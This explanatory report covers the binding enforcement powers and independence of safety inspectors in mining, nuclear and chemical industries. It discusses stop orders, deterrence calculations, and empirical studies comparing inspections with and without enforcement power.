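# Binding enforcement powers of third-party safety inspectors in high-hazard industries

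## What safety inspectors can be empowered to do

Safety inspectors examine workplaces, machines and industrial processes for conditions that could injure or kill people. Their work matters most in high-hazard industries, such as mining, nuclear power, chemicals and aviation, where one failure can kill many people. A third-party inspector is someone from outside the operator, which is the company or agency that runs the hazardous activity. The inspector is usually a government official, sometimes an employee of a private auditing firm, and in a few places a worker elected by other workers.

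Inspectors differ in power, meaning what they can make the operator do, and in dependence, meaning who appoints, pays, assigns and can dismiss them. The International Labour Organization's *Labour Inspection Convention, 1947 (No. 81)*, a treaty on public inspectors, has rules on both. It came into force in 1950, and by May 2016, 145 countries had ratified it, though the United States had not. Countries may exempt mining and transport, which can leave out some of the most dangerous work.

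### The scale of power

Inspectors can do little without powers of access, though these powers alone do not oblige the operator to change anything. The convention lets inspectors enter any workplace liable to inspection at any hour without notice, question staff in private, demand the records that the law requires the employer to keep, and take away samples.

An inspector may also have the right to publish findings. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates serious chemical accidents and must report their facts and probable causes to the public in writing. According to its *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026), the board issued 22 final reports in three years on accidents that killed 28 people. Any effect of publication depends on whether insurers, neighbours, customers or legislators respond.

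Recommending goes a little further, because the inspector also names a remedy. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates US transport accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot require anyone to carry them out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* notes. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can't require them* reports that, after a fatal subway collision in Washington in 2009, a board member pointed out that the board had urged the replacement of older cars years before. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear-weapons sites, has the same limitation. Inspectors who may only report and recommend are advisory inspectors.

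Binding power is legal or contractual authority to require an operator to act, with a sanction behind it. Its mildest common form is the citation, a formal finding that the operator broke a particular rule, which may carry a fine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US commercial reactors, scales its responses to the seriousness of the violation, according to its *Enforcement Program Overview*. Inspectors normally record a violation of low significance in a public report without citing it, though the operator must still correct it. For a more serious violation, the agency issues a notice of violation, which normally requires a written reply, and it may add a civil penalty. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2022 lists 73 of these more serious actions, with 18 proposed fines totaling $283,100, an average of less than $16,000 each. Fines that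 small can hardly trouble the owner of a power reactor, so much of a citation's force must come from the record it leaves and from what the agency could do next.

An inspector with more power can order an employer to fix a violation by a deadline. In Britain, this order is called an improvement notice. The *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2015) of the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator, allows an inspector who believes an employer is breaking the law to serve a notice and set the deadline. An employer who ignores the notice commits a crime.

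A stop order is a stronger power, a binding instruction to halt an operation or withdraw people from it. US mining law calls it a withdrawal order, and British law calls it a prohibition notice. A British inspector can serve a prohibition notice without finding any breach of the law, because a risk of serious personal injury is enough, and the notice can take effect at once. Elsewhere the usual legal ground is imminent danger, meaning a hazard likely to cause death or serious harm before slower means can remove it. Some inspectors who find such a hazard cannot order a halt themselves. Under OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, a section of US workplace law, the inspector warns the workers and the employer and recommends that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. Congress considered letting the Labor Department shut plants temporarily but rejected the idea,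 as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in a case about workers who refuse dangerous tasks.

Where an operator needs a licence, the heaviest sanction is revocation, because it shuts down the whole operation, while a stop order may close only part of it for a few hours. The NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a reactor's licence, even without a violation if public health or safety is at issue. Its orders normally take effect after 30 days, which gives the licensee time to request a hearing, but the agency can make them effective immediately.

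These powers need not all belong to the same person. The inspector at the site may be able to issue citations, while only an agency head can suspend a licence and only a judge can close a plant. Where a country's legal system does not let inspectors issue orders themselves, the convention accepts a right to apply to an authority that can. Inspectors may also hold a power without using it. The convention leaves them free to warn and advise instead of starting proceedings, and the Health and Safety Executive tells its inspectors to consider the economic effect of their actions. Two inspectorates can therefore look equal in a comparison of statutes even though one stops work every week and the other never has.

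### The scale of dependence

An inspector has a conflict of interest when their pay, career or mandate gives them a stake in a finding that suits the operator. Four questions reveal most of these conflicts: who appoints the inspector, who pays them, who decides which sites they visit, and who can end their appointment.

For the least independent inspectors, the answer to all four questions is the operator. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries to draw lessons for AI, and classes auditors by who selects them. In its scheme, internal auditors serve the firm's private interests, and an outside auditor selected by the audited firm has a reason to be lenient because it hopes to be selected again. Some regulators go further and let the operator's own staff or contractors perform official checks, which is called delegated inspection. Nilsen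 (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, reports the view of Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, that "self-inspections" which missed safety problems were part of the collusion between government and utility that preceded the 2011 Fukushima meltdown in Japan.

An industry body is one step removed from any single company. US nuclear companies, for example, maintain their own safety group alongside the federal inspectors. Such a group answers to all its members together, and they share an interest in both preventing an accident that would discredit every plant and keeping costs moderate.

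A public agency that employs safety inspectors may also have a stake in the activity they inspect, because it promotes the industry or owns the plant. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated American nuclear power until Congress split the two roles in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety standards, and the Department of Energy is now responsible for promotion. *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) recounts this history.

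An independent regulator has no such second role, and its staff have some protection from people who dislike their findings. The convention requires inspectors to be public officials with stable employment, independent of changes of government and of "improper external influences". It also forbids them to have any direct or indirect interest in the businesses they supervise, subject to exceptions in national law. The usual American example is the NRC as Congress designed it in 1974.

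Workers can also choose inspectors. A 2011 Resources Safety guide to Western Australia's *Mines Safety and Inspection Act* describes how miners in each district elected "employee's inspectors" for up to four years. Candidates needed a supervisor's certificate and at least five years of practical work underground. Elected inspectors had powers similar to those of government inspectors, but they needed the State Mining Engineer's permission to start a prosecution. Miners face the danger themselves, which gives them a reason to want a strict inspector, but they also lose wages when a mine closes, so the inspectors they elect are not fully independent.

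### Why the two scales are separate

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board is independent but nearly powerless. It regulates nobody, so it has no rules of its own to defend, and the law gives its five members fixed five-year terms. But it cannot cite or fine anyone, and operators could lawfully have declined any of the 1,025 recommendations it had issued by the end of September 2025. Its independence also has limits. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace-health specialists, reported from an official audit that only two of the five seats were filled on that date, and that with a single member the board could approve a budget but not investigation reports or recommendations. Congress voted the board $14 million for 2026, according to ASSP's *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026), but the president's next budget, summarised in the board's *Budget Request FY 2027*, proposed no funding for it.

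Conversely, an agency may have every legal power but little wish to use it against the industry. This is called regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. If Macfarlane is right about Japan, Fukushima is an example. Capture is harder to establish than dependence because it is a claim about conduct, whereas anyone can look up who appoints and pays an inspector. A regulator that seldom penalises anyone may be captured, or it may oversee an industry that follows the rules.

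President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, the first such dismissal in the agency's history. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* quotes the White House on the need for leaders to row "in the same direction" and reports Hanson's reply that there was no cause. An Energy Department official told a meeting that summer to assume that the NRC would do whatever the administration told it to, according to records described in ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear*, and more than 400 people have left the agency since Trump took office. Nilsen saw an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, though it would spare the resident inspectors, typically two at each plant. The agency's chair, Ho Nieh, rejects the charge that it has lost its autonomy and says that demand for electricity requires faster licensing (Acharya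 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*). The NRC still has the authority to suspend a licence. Its commissioners' jobs are now less secure if they vote to do so, though that alone does not prove capture.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. The older doctrine survives only as an exception for agencies that exercise no executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure, and the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among them. On that reading, Congress cannot shield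 the heads of a federal body that can give operators orders, though it may still be able to shield the heads of one that only advises. The Court left open whether lower officials, including most working inspectors, can still be protected from dismissal.

### Public inspectors and private auditors

Third-party inspectors can be public officials or private auditors, whose positions are very different. A public inspector is paid by the government, has statutory powers and faces pressure mainly through politics and budgets. A private auditor works for a client and usually faces pressure from the fear of losing the next contract. The auditor's usual sanction is to withhold a certificate or write an unfavourable report. Stein and colleagues found that US public bodies are heavily involved in devising the checks on aircraft, gathering the evidence and judging it, while for radio devices private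 auditors gather and judge the evidence and the public body oversees the auditors. Public involvement tended to be greater where the potential harm was greater and the information more sensitive. The study did not measure whether the audits worked.

Applying evidence about private auditors to government inspectors, or the reverse, requires an argument that the evidence carries over. An experiment that changes who pays a private auditor can show much about conflicts of interest in pay, but it does not directly show how a civil servant who fears a minister would act. Similarly, a study in which government fines reduce injuries does not show whether a private auditor with a contractual right to halt work would dare to use it against a paying client.

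### What counts as effective

The convention requires each national inspectorate to publish yearly figures on visits, violations, penalties, industrial accidents and occupational diseases. Visits and penalties measure effort. A rise in violations can mean worse workplaces or more thorough inspectors. A better near-term measure is the number of hazards that operators correct after an inspection. Corrections are frequent enough to count and happen soon after the visit, but the count may give a missing sign the same weight as a failing pressure valve.

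Injury and death counts measure the purpose of inspection more directly, and most researchers doing statistical studies would prefer to use them. But injury figures often begin with the operator's own reports. Fear of a stricter inspectorate may lead an operator to hide injuries or to record them properly, and either response changes the count without making anyone safer. Deaths are harder to hide but rarer, so researchers need data from many workplaces or many years to distinguish a real difference from chance.

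Data are especially scarce for rare catastrophes. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is still the worst in US commercial nuclear power. The Chemical Safety Board sent investigators to just over 180 incidents between 1998 and 2025, about seven a year across the whole American chemical industry. Suppose that a reactor suffers a serious accident once in 10,000 years of operation, and that a new inspection power halves the rate. A country with 100 reactors, which accumulates 1,000 reactor-years in a decade, would have about a 90% chance of a decade without an accident under the old rules (*e*⁻⁰·¹) and about a 95% chance under the new ones (*e*⁻⁰·⁰⁵). Because an accident-free decade is likely in either case, it provides almost no evidence about the new power's effect. Even after a thousand years, the expected totals would be ten accidents and five, and chance could still obscure the difference.

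Nuclear accidents are so rare that nobody can yet check the claim in The Regulatory Review that they became more probable when the NRC lost its protection. The claim may well be correct, but it rests on reasoning about institutions, and there will not be enough accidents to test it for a very long time. Researchers instead study more common events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as gas build-ups, failed valves and near misses, and use inquiries into the few disasters that have happened. A plant with few falls and burns can still be close to an explosion, so evidence from common events is a sound substitute only if the hazards that inspectors find and correct are the ones that would have caused a disaster.

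## How an order to stop work operates and why it should deter

In August 2012, a federal inspector tested the air in a roof cavity at Jim Walter Resources' No. 7 coal mine in Alabama and found more than 5% methane. Methane can explode when it makes up 5% to 15% of the air. A vehicle that was not explosion-proof was nearby, and the inspector immediately ordered miners out of the area. The National Law Review's *Imminent Danger Rulings Reveal Divergent Opinions Among Mine Safety Commissioners* describes the three-year legal dispute that followed.

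### One stop order, step by step

The inspector worked for the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the part of the US Labor Department that inspects mines. The order came under section 107(a) of the Mine Act, whose current text is in the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining*. An inspector can use this section only after finding an imminent danger, meaning that death or serious harm "could reasonably be expected" before a repair, but the operator need not have broken any rule.

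The inspector then decides how far the danger extends and orders the operator to withdraw everyone from that area and keep them out. The inspector must put the order in writing, sign it, and describe the hazard and the area in detail. The order takes effect without a hearing. The only people who may stay or enter are those whose work will remove the hazard, public officials whose duties take them there, qualified representatives of the miners, and consultants to any of these.

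At the Alabama mine, miners moved a ventilation curtain, which steers fresh air, about 20 feet forward. The gas dispersed within 15 seconds, and the whole job took less than 20 minutes. Even after a repair, the area stays closed until an inspector determines that the danger and its causes are gone. If an operator disobeys an order, MSHA tells its inspectors to issue a citation for that too, and the Secretary of Labor can ask a federal court for an injunction.

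The operator has 30 days to appeal to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), which is separate from MSHA. An administrative law judge hears the case first, the commissioners may review the judge's decision, and a federal appeals court may review theirs. Miners' representatives can also appeal, even against a decision to lift an order. Neither the commission nor a court may suspend an imminent danger order during the appeal, so even an operator who wins loses production while the order is in force.

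Jim Walter Resources lost before the judge, and in September 2015 the commissioners upheld the order three to two. One commissioner in the majority relied on evidence that the vehicle could have returned to the passage below the cavity and ignited the gas. The other two thought an explosive level of methane where miners work or travel was enough by itself to justify the order. The dissenters pointed out that the vehicle was out of service at least 200 feet away, that no miners were in the passage, and that the inspector had not first considered whether someone could quickly clear the gas.

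Operators can also lose an appeal by using the wrong procedure. FMSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. National Lime and Stone Company* concerns an imminent danger order of 14 April 2025. The company asked MSHA for a conference, believing this counted as an appeal. It discovered its mistake eight days after the deadline, but a majority of the commissioners let the case go ahead.

The commissioner who dissented in that case, Moshe Marvit, lost his job in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had dismissed him and that two other commissioners' terms would end in August. FMSHRC has since announced that it will resume reviewing cases when it regains a quorum. An imminent danger order remains in force while the operator waits for review, but MSHA cannot count a contested violation when setting later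 penalties until the case is final.

### Orders without an imminent danger

Most violations pose no immediate threat to life. Section 104 of the Act sets out a series of steps for dealing with them. An inspector who believes that an operator has broken a rule must issue a citation with a deadline for correction. Withdrawal orders follow if the operator misses the deadline or keeps committing serious violations. An "unwarrantable failure" is, roughly, conduct worse than ordinary negligence, and a "significant and substantial" violation is one that could contribute substantially to a hazard.

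| Withdrawal order | What the inspector must find | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger, section 107(a) | An imminent danger, with or without a violation | The danger and its causes are gone |
| Uncorrected violation, section 104(b) | The operator missed the deadline and does not deserve more time | The operator has corrected the violation |
| Unwarrantable failure, section 104(d) | A second unwarrantable failure within 90 days of a citation for a significant and substantial one | The operator has corrected the violation, though similar violations bring new orders until an inspection finds none |
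| Pattern of violations, section 104(e) | A significant and substantial violation within 90 days of a written notice that the mine has a pattern of them | The operator has corrected the violation, though each new one brings another order until an inspection of the whole mine finds none |

An inspector must also remove any miner who lacks the required safety training. The miner keeps full pay while training.

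Operators have a better chance of pausing a section 104 order. Under the appeal rules in the U.S. Code, the commission may grant temporary relief after a hearing if the operator is likely to win and the relief will not endanger miners. Inspectors can also use both sections against the same hazard. In a case before FMSHRC (1991), MSHA had issued Eastern Associated Coal an imminent danger order and an unwarrantable failure order for a single condition, and a judge had upheld both.

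Pattern status is rare and severe. In December 2022 MSHA gave Morton Salt a pattern notice based on 45 citations for loose ground in a mine's roof and walls, according to FMSHRC. Inspectors then found more violations and issued withdrawal orders. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, says pattern status makes it extremely difficult for a mine to keep operating.

### British and South African orders

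British law sets a lower threshold for stopping work than American mining law, because an inspector can issue a prohibition notice under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 even when the risk is not imminent. The employer has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice remains in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court considered a notice about corroded stairways on a North Sea oil platform. After the notice was issued, the operator had the metal tested and found that it was strong enough. The court held that a tribunal may consider such evidence even though the inspector could not have had it.

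South Africa's wording is broader still. *Managing health and safety enforcement in South African mining* (Colyn, Foster and Nolan, 2026), a guide for mining companies, explains that section 54 of the Mine Health and Safety Act lets an inspector halt all or part of a mine if the inspector has reason to believe that something "endangers, or may endanger" anyone's health or safety. The Chief Inspector must then confirm, change or cancel the halt as soon as practicable. A section 55 compliance notice requires the employer to correct a violation, usually without stopping work. In 2024/25 inspectors issued more closure notices under section 54 (629) than compliance notices (552), though most closures covered only part of a mine.

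The courts have limited this power. In 2017 the Labour Court set aside instructions that had in effect closed an entire AngloGold Ashanti mine because of conditions on one level. The court held that inspectors must have objective facts to support their belief and may order only what is necessary for safety. An employer can appeal to the Chief Inspector and then to the Labour Court but must normally obey in the meantime. In all three countries the halt usually continues during an appeal. Only the US Mine Act forbids courts to suspend it, and only when the order is for imminent danger.

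### The operator's calculation

A stop order protects the people it removes from danger. It may also influence operators whom no inspector has visited yet, if they fear a halt enough to fix hazards in advance. Economists usually model this by supposing that an operator compares the cost of obeying the rules with the expected cost of breaking them. Let *c* be the cost of compliance, *p* the chance of being caught, *F* the fine, *d* the number of days halted and *L* the loss for each day. The operator complies if

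*c* < *p* × (*F* + *d* × *L*)

Suppose better ventilation would cost a mine $500,000, the chance of being caught without it is 0.3, and the fine is $50,000. With only the fine, the operator's expected loss is 0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000, so ignoring the rule is much cheaper. If being caught also halts work for five days, at $400,000 a day, the expected loss rises to 0.3 × ($50,000 + $2,000,000) = $615,000, and installing the ventilation becomes cheaper.

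A fine could have the same effect only if it exceeded about $1.7 million. Wildfire, in *Mine Safety*, a 2012 law review article, puts the top penalty under a 2006 amendment at $220,000 for each "flagrant" violation. In this example, a fine of that size would mean an expected loss of $66,000. Routine fines were far smaller. Before the explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners in 2010, many proposed penalties there for build-ups of combustible material were as low as $100. Judges also often reduce fines on appeal, as Wildfire notes, but they cannot restore a lost day of production.

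The result in this example depends heavily on the halt lasting five days. If it lasts 20 minutes, as it might have done in Alabama, it costs about $5,600, and the expected loss from the fine and halt together is less than $17,000. An imminent danger order can therefore save lives without deterring operators much. Halts deter more when repairs are slow, or when one order is likely to follow another, as under pattern status. Operators can monitor their risk of pattern status with an online calculator from the U.S. Department of Labor (2024), which shows how a mine compares with the screening criteria.

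The daily loss is also hard to estimate. Coal left in the ground today can be mined next month, so a halt may delay more income than it destroys. But idled miners may be able to claim pay. FMSHRC (1990) considered one such claim, which the United Mine Workers brought against Ranger Fuel after an imminent danger order idled the union's members.

The chance of being caught matters as much as the sanction. In the worked example, the operator complies only if that chance is above about 24%. The threshold falls to about 20% if the calculation includes the $500,000 repair, which an operator who is caught must still make. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report by advocates of stronger mine safety rules, describes understaffing and funding cuts at MSHA. If inspectors find fewer violations as a result, some operators could rationally stop complying even though the statutory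 penalties haven't changed.

Stillhouse Mining took such a gamble in Kentucky. Around midnight on 3 December 2006, it turned off its mine fan, disabled the alarm and mined coal for six hours on a shift that did not normally produce any. The judge, whose decision Wildfire quotes, concluded that the company had gambled on finishing before inspectors arrived at their usual time. It extracted 700 tons, and the judge approved fines of $761,000. If the coal was worth $50 a ton, or $35,000 in all, even a 5% chance of those fines should have made the scheme unprofitable. A sanction deters only operators who know about it and believe they will face it, so either the company thought its chance of being caught was tiny or it did not expect such large fines under a law that was only months old.

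### The inspector's calculation

An inspector deciding whether to halt work must weigh a definite, immediate cost against an accident that may never happen. Suppose a halt costs $2 million and would prevent an accident costing $100 million. The halt saves more than it costs, on average, if the chance of the accident is above 2%, because 2% of $100 million is $2 million. At exactly 2%, an average of 49 out of every 50 halts would interrupt work that would have ended safely, and nobody could tell afterwards which halts had prevented an accident.

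Shorter halts are worth ordering at much lower risks. If 20 minutes of lost production cost $5,600, stopping is worthwhile even if the chance of a $100 million accident is one in 18,000. By that measure, the two commissioners in the Alabama case who thought explosive methane was enough to justify an order had the better policy. But the dissenters were interpreting a statute that asks whether serious harm could reasonably be expected, and a chance of one in 18,000 hardly meets that test.

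The inspector personally pays for neither the halt nor the accident, but may take the blame for either. Suppose that an inspector gives the prospect of complaints and a reversal on appeal the same weight as an extra $3 million cost whenever a halt proves unnecessary. Stopping then seems worthwhile only if, in millions of dollars,

*q* × 100 > 2 + (1 − *q*) × 3

which means a chance of accident above about 4.9%. Work with a 3% or 4% chance of disaster would continue, even though stopping it would be worth the cost. If the blame weighs as much as $10 million, the threshold rises to almost 11%. Fear of blame for a missed disaster pulls the other way, but disasters are rare, while a mine manager may complain the same afternoon.

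American case law adds to this pressure. FMSHRC (1991) cancelled an order issued to Utah Power & Light over poor visibility because the threat was not impending. Wildfire explains that, under this decision, inspectors who order an immediate withdrawal without an imminent threat abuse their discretion, even if they act in good faith. In another case, FMSHRC agreed with a judge that methane above 1.5% at a Colorado mine was not an imminent danger, partly because it had not reached an explosive level. A judge also ruled against an inspector who had insisted on bringing miners to the surface while a fire burned in a connected shaft. Wildfire proposed that MSHA write a broader definition of imminent danger and rely on the courts to defer to it, but the US Supreme Court abandoned that kind of deference in 2024. The British approach may put less pressure on inspectors, because a tribunal can cancel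 a notice based on evidence that appeared later, so losing an appeal does not necessarily mean that the inspector made a mistake.

An inspector's reluctance also weakens deterrence. If inspectors catch the violation at the earlier example's mine, which needs $500,000 of ventilation, 30% of the time but order the five-day halt in only half of those cases, the expected loss falls from $615,000 to $315,000. The operator then no longer has a financial reason to comply.

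### Persuasion first

Many scholars of regulation think inspectors should seldom begin with sanctions. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, contains the best-known version of this argument and pictures enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, inspectors advise and persuade, and most cases should end there. If persuasion fails, inspectors move up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking the operator's licence. They move back down when the operator starts to cooperate.

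One reason to start at the base is that many operators break rules without weighing the risks and benefits. They may have misunderstood a rule, or a tired supervisor may have missed a check, and advice can then fix the problem more cheaply than a penalty. Punishing an operator who is willing to comply may also cause resentment, so that managers do only what the rules demand and contest every citation.

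A second reason is that inspectors depend on candour. They see only a small part of what happens at a site and rely on people there to tell them about faults and near misses. If an honest report can lead to a five-day halt, managers may stop writing things down. In the ventilation example, if the chance of being caught fell from 30% to 20%, the expected loss would fall to $410,000, less than the cost of compliance. Harsh sanctions could therefore weaken deterrence. The danger is greatest where only managers know about a hazard. Miners can report hazards too, and the Mine Act forbids operators to punish them for it. At Stillhouse, a worried miner phoned an MSHA supervisor at home.

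Ayres and Braithwaite wanted inspectors to keep severe sanctions, arguing that persuasion works best when both sides know that the inspector can do something worse. In the ventilation example, an inspector who finds the fault, asks for a repair by Friday and promises to return has raised the operator's chance of being caught again to almost 100%. If the inspector can only impose the $50,000 fine, refusing is still much cheaper than the $500,000 repair. If the inspector can also order the five-day halt, refusing costs $2,050,000, and a polite request will probably be enough.

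The threat must also be believable. Few operators would expect an agency to revoke a licence over a missing guardrail, so an inspector with no milder sanction may have little influence over everyday hazards. An order that closes one section of a mine for a few hours is much easier to use. The steps in section 104 of the Mine Act resemble the upper part of the pyramid, but the base is missing because an inspector who believes an operator has broken a rule must issue a citation, whereas British inspectors may just give advice. An inspector can't work up the pyramid step by step when methane has reached an explosive level, so imminent danger orders need a separate route.

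Another weakness of persuasion is that outsiders can seldom see it. The Queensland Ombudsman's *The Regulation of Mine Safety in Queensland* (2008) examined an Australian inspectorate that preferred informal methods and rarely prosecuted. The ombudsman accepted that suspending a mine was a grave step that could threaten the operator's finances, but thought it was sometimes the only appropriate response. The ombudsman did not establish that the industry had captured the inspectorate, but found the suspicion reasonable, partly because inspectors had not recorded much of their informal work and so had little evidence to defend themselves.

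## Comparisons of inspections with and without enforcement power

Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works best when backed by a sanction. If so, inspectors who can use sanctions should get more hazards fixed than equally skilled inspectors who cannot. *The Impact of Enforcement Capabilities on the Effectiveness of Public Assessment* (Soriano-Serrano, Carrillo-Castrillo and colleagues, 2020) is the closest test of that prediction. It compared olive oil mills in the Spanish province of Jaén, 43 whose inspectors could compel repairs and 72 whose inspectors could only recommend them. Mills where inspectors could compel repairs corrected 82% of recorded hazards, compared with 25% at the other mills.

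### Olive mills in Andalusia

Spanish law happened to allow a comparison of inspectors with and without binding power. Spain's national labour inspectors have full legal powers, but most trained as lawyers. Regional prevention centres employ engineers and scientists, who have advised workplaces since the 1970s without any power over them. A 2005 decree let some of these advisers become "authorised technicians", who can require repairs. The centre in Jaén then had two groups of inspectors with the same training and at least two years' experience of olive mills, and only one group had binding power. Both groups worked for the same public body, so the study varied their power but not their dependence. The experiment with auditors in Gujarat, India, described in a later section, varied who paid the auditors.

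The researchers drew the mills at random from official lists and left out any that the national inspectors had visited during the study. Every mill had fewer than 50 workers. Both groups of inspectors used the same list of 31 risks, from falls to explosions, and counted those they rated serious or worse. They set a deadline of up to six months for repairs and then returned to check. Authorised technicians required the repairs and proposed a sanction if any were missing, while advisers only recommended repairs and could do nothing if the mill ignored them.

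| Type of hazard | Corrected when required | Corrected when recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Premises and installations | 121 of 152 (80%) | 89 of 311 (29%) |
| Machinery and tools | 177 of 217 (82%) | 101 of 391 (26%) |
| Electrical installations | 46 of 54 (85%) | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| Protective equipment | 6 of 6 (100%) | 0 of 11 (0%) |
| Dangerous products | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Fire prevention and protection | 29 of 34 (85%) | 25 of 134 (19%) |

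The first column totals 381 of 466, trivially different from the 379 of 463 in the article's text. Twenty-five mills fixed all 295 hazards the technicians required them to fix. Another 17 left 87 of their 168 hazards uncorrected, and the technicians reported them to the national inspectorate. Even these 17 fixed about half, roughly twice the average rate at the advisers' mills. Most of the effect therefore came from the threat of a sanction, before anyone imposed one.

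The article's figures for the advisers' mills contain a larger discrepancy. It gives their average number of hazards as 12.7 before the visits and 7.4 afterwards, a fall of about 42%. But 912 hazards minus 229 corrections leaves 683, or 9.5 per mill, a fall of 25%. Subtracting 379, the number of corrections in the other group, leaves 533, or 7.4 per mill, so the researchers probably subtracted the wrong number. Their confidence interval for the proportion corrected at the advisers' mills, 7% to 30%, also excludes 42%. The correct figure is almost certainly 25%, but even if it were 42%, the technicians would still have achieved nearly twice as much.

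A more serious weakness is that the inspectors scored their own results. Technicians who recorded a hazard as uncorrected had to start a sanction procedure, with its paperwork and arguments, which gave them a reason to record uncorrected hazards as corrected, whereas advisers had no such reason. This bias would exaggerate the effect of enforcement power, but it would have to be very large to explain the whole effect. If the technicians' mills really corrected only 25% of their hazards, about 116, the technicians must have wrongly recorded about 263 others as corrected, more than half of all the hazards they found.

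The mix of hazards doesn't explain the gap either. The advisers' mills averaged more than twice as many fire hazards, which may have been expensive to fix, but they corrected less than 30% of the hazards in every category. The study's significance tests overstate its precision because they treat each hazard as an independent observation, and a manager who fixes one fault is likely to fix others. The study also had no group without inspections, so nobody knows how many of the advisers' 229 corrections would have happened anyway.

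The finding is therefore convincing for small olive mills. It is harder to extend to refineries or reactors, whose operators employ safety specialists who may already know about a hazard and lawyers who can contest an order. The study also counted hazards, not injuries.

### Home care in Norway

A randomised trial of municipal home-care services in 96 Norwegian municipalities compared inspection with guidance and included a group that received neither. In the inspection group, labour inspectors checked services against a standard list, and any breach triggered a formal order. They found breaches in 28 of 29 municipalities, with an average of seven each. In the guidance group, managers and staff representatives attended a half-day workshop where inspectors advised them on problems at their own workplaces.

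Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues (2022), in *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk*, asked managers some months after the inspections and workshops whether they had made improvements or planned to. Among managers whose services had been inspected, 35 of 36 said yes, compared with 28 of 36 after a workshop and 42 of 52 in the group that received neither. The workshop guidance thus made no detectable difference, although the two groups rated their inspection or workshop about equally useful. The answers are weak evidence of actual change because they include plans and because managers under a legal order have an obvious reason to claim progress.

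The workers' health did not measurably improve. *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* (Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2024) followed sick leave for 18 months. After inspections, workers took an estimated 11% fewer days off for muscle, joint and mental disorders than the control group, but the confidence interval ran from 50% fewer to 59% more. The trial was too small to rule out either a large benefit or some harm, and the COVID-19 pandemic began soon after the visits. Another paper from the same project found no effect on a wide range of working conditions, which makes an undetected health benefit less likely.

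Garshol and colleagues suggest that inspections work better on tangible hazards. An inspector can see that a guardrail is missing and order the operator to fit one. Conflicting demands on a carer are also a hazard, but they are much harder to observe or to correct with a single order. If this explanation is correct, the results in Jaén and Norway are compatible, because binding power gets operators to do what inspectors can specify, and many causes of ill health in home care are difficult to specify.

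### Inspection compared with no inspection

The best evidence on injuries comes from studies that compare inspected workplaces with uninspected ones. The inspectors in these studies could issue citations and fines, so the results do not separate the effect of that power from the effect of the visit.

California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some employers in high-injury industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable effect on employment, sales or survival. The study was not a fully randomised experiment because the researchers could not identify the pool from which the agency had drawn its sample, so they built a comparison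 group by matching firms on industry, region and other characteristics. The US Department of Labor's review therefore classes the study as nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate.

The same team later studied a lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used from 2001 to 2010 to select workplaces for inspection. It covered 13,251 workplaces, most with injury rates two to four times the national average. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the project's funder, Arnold Ventures, selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, and those that OSHA actually inspected had 4% fewer. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07).

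The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger effect, 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer per inspection. The longer follow-up may account for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that OSHA inspected about a quarter of the unselected workplaces within the next three years, which shrinks the gap between the two groups unless the analysis corrects for it. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so even at the lower estimate of 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection, the agency spent about $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented, excluding employers' costs.

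*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 studies and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury (relative risk 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.97). It also estimated, from five studies, that their risk of breaking safety rules was 32% lower, but the confidence interval (0.45 to 1.01) just includes no effect. Nearly all the variation among the studies reflected real differences in what they measured and where, so neither average describes a typical inspection. The two newest injury studies, one of them the OSHA lottery study, together found an 11% reduction in injury risk, close to the California result. A reduction of around 10% is more credible than 25% because it is what the better-designed studies found.

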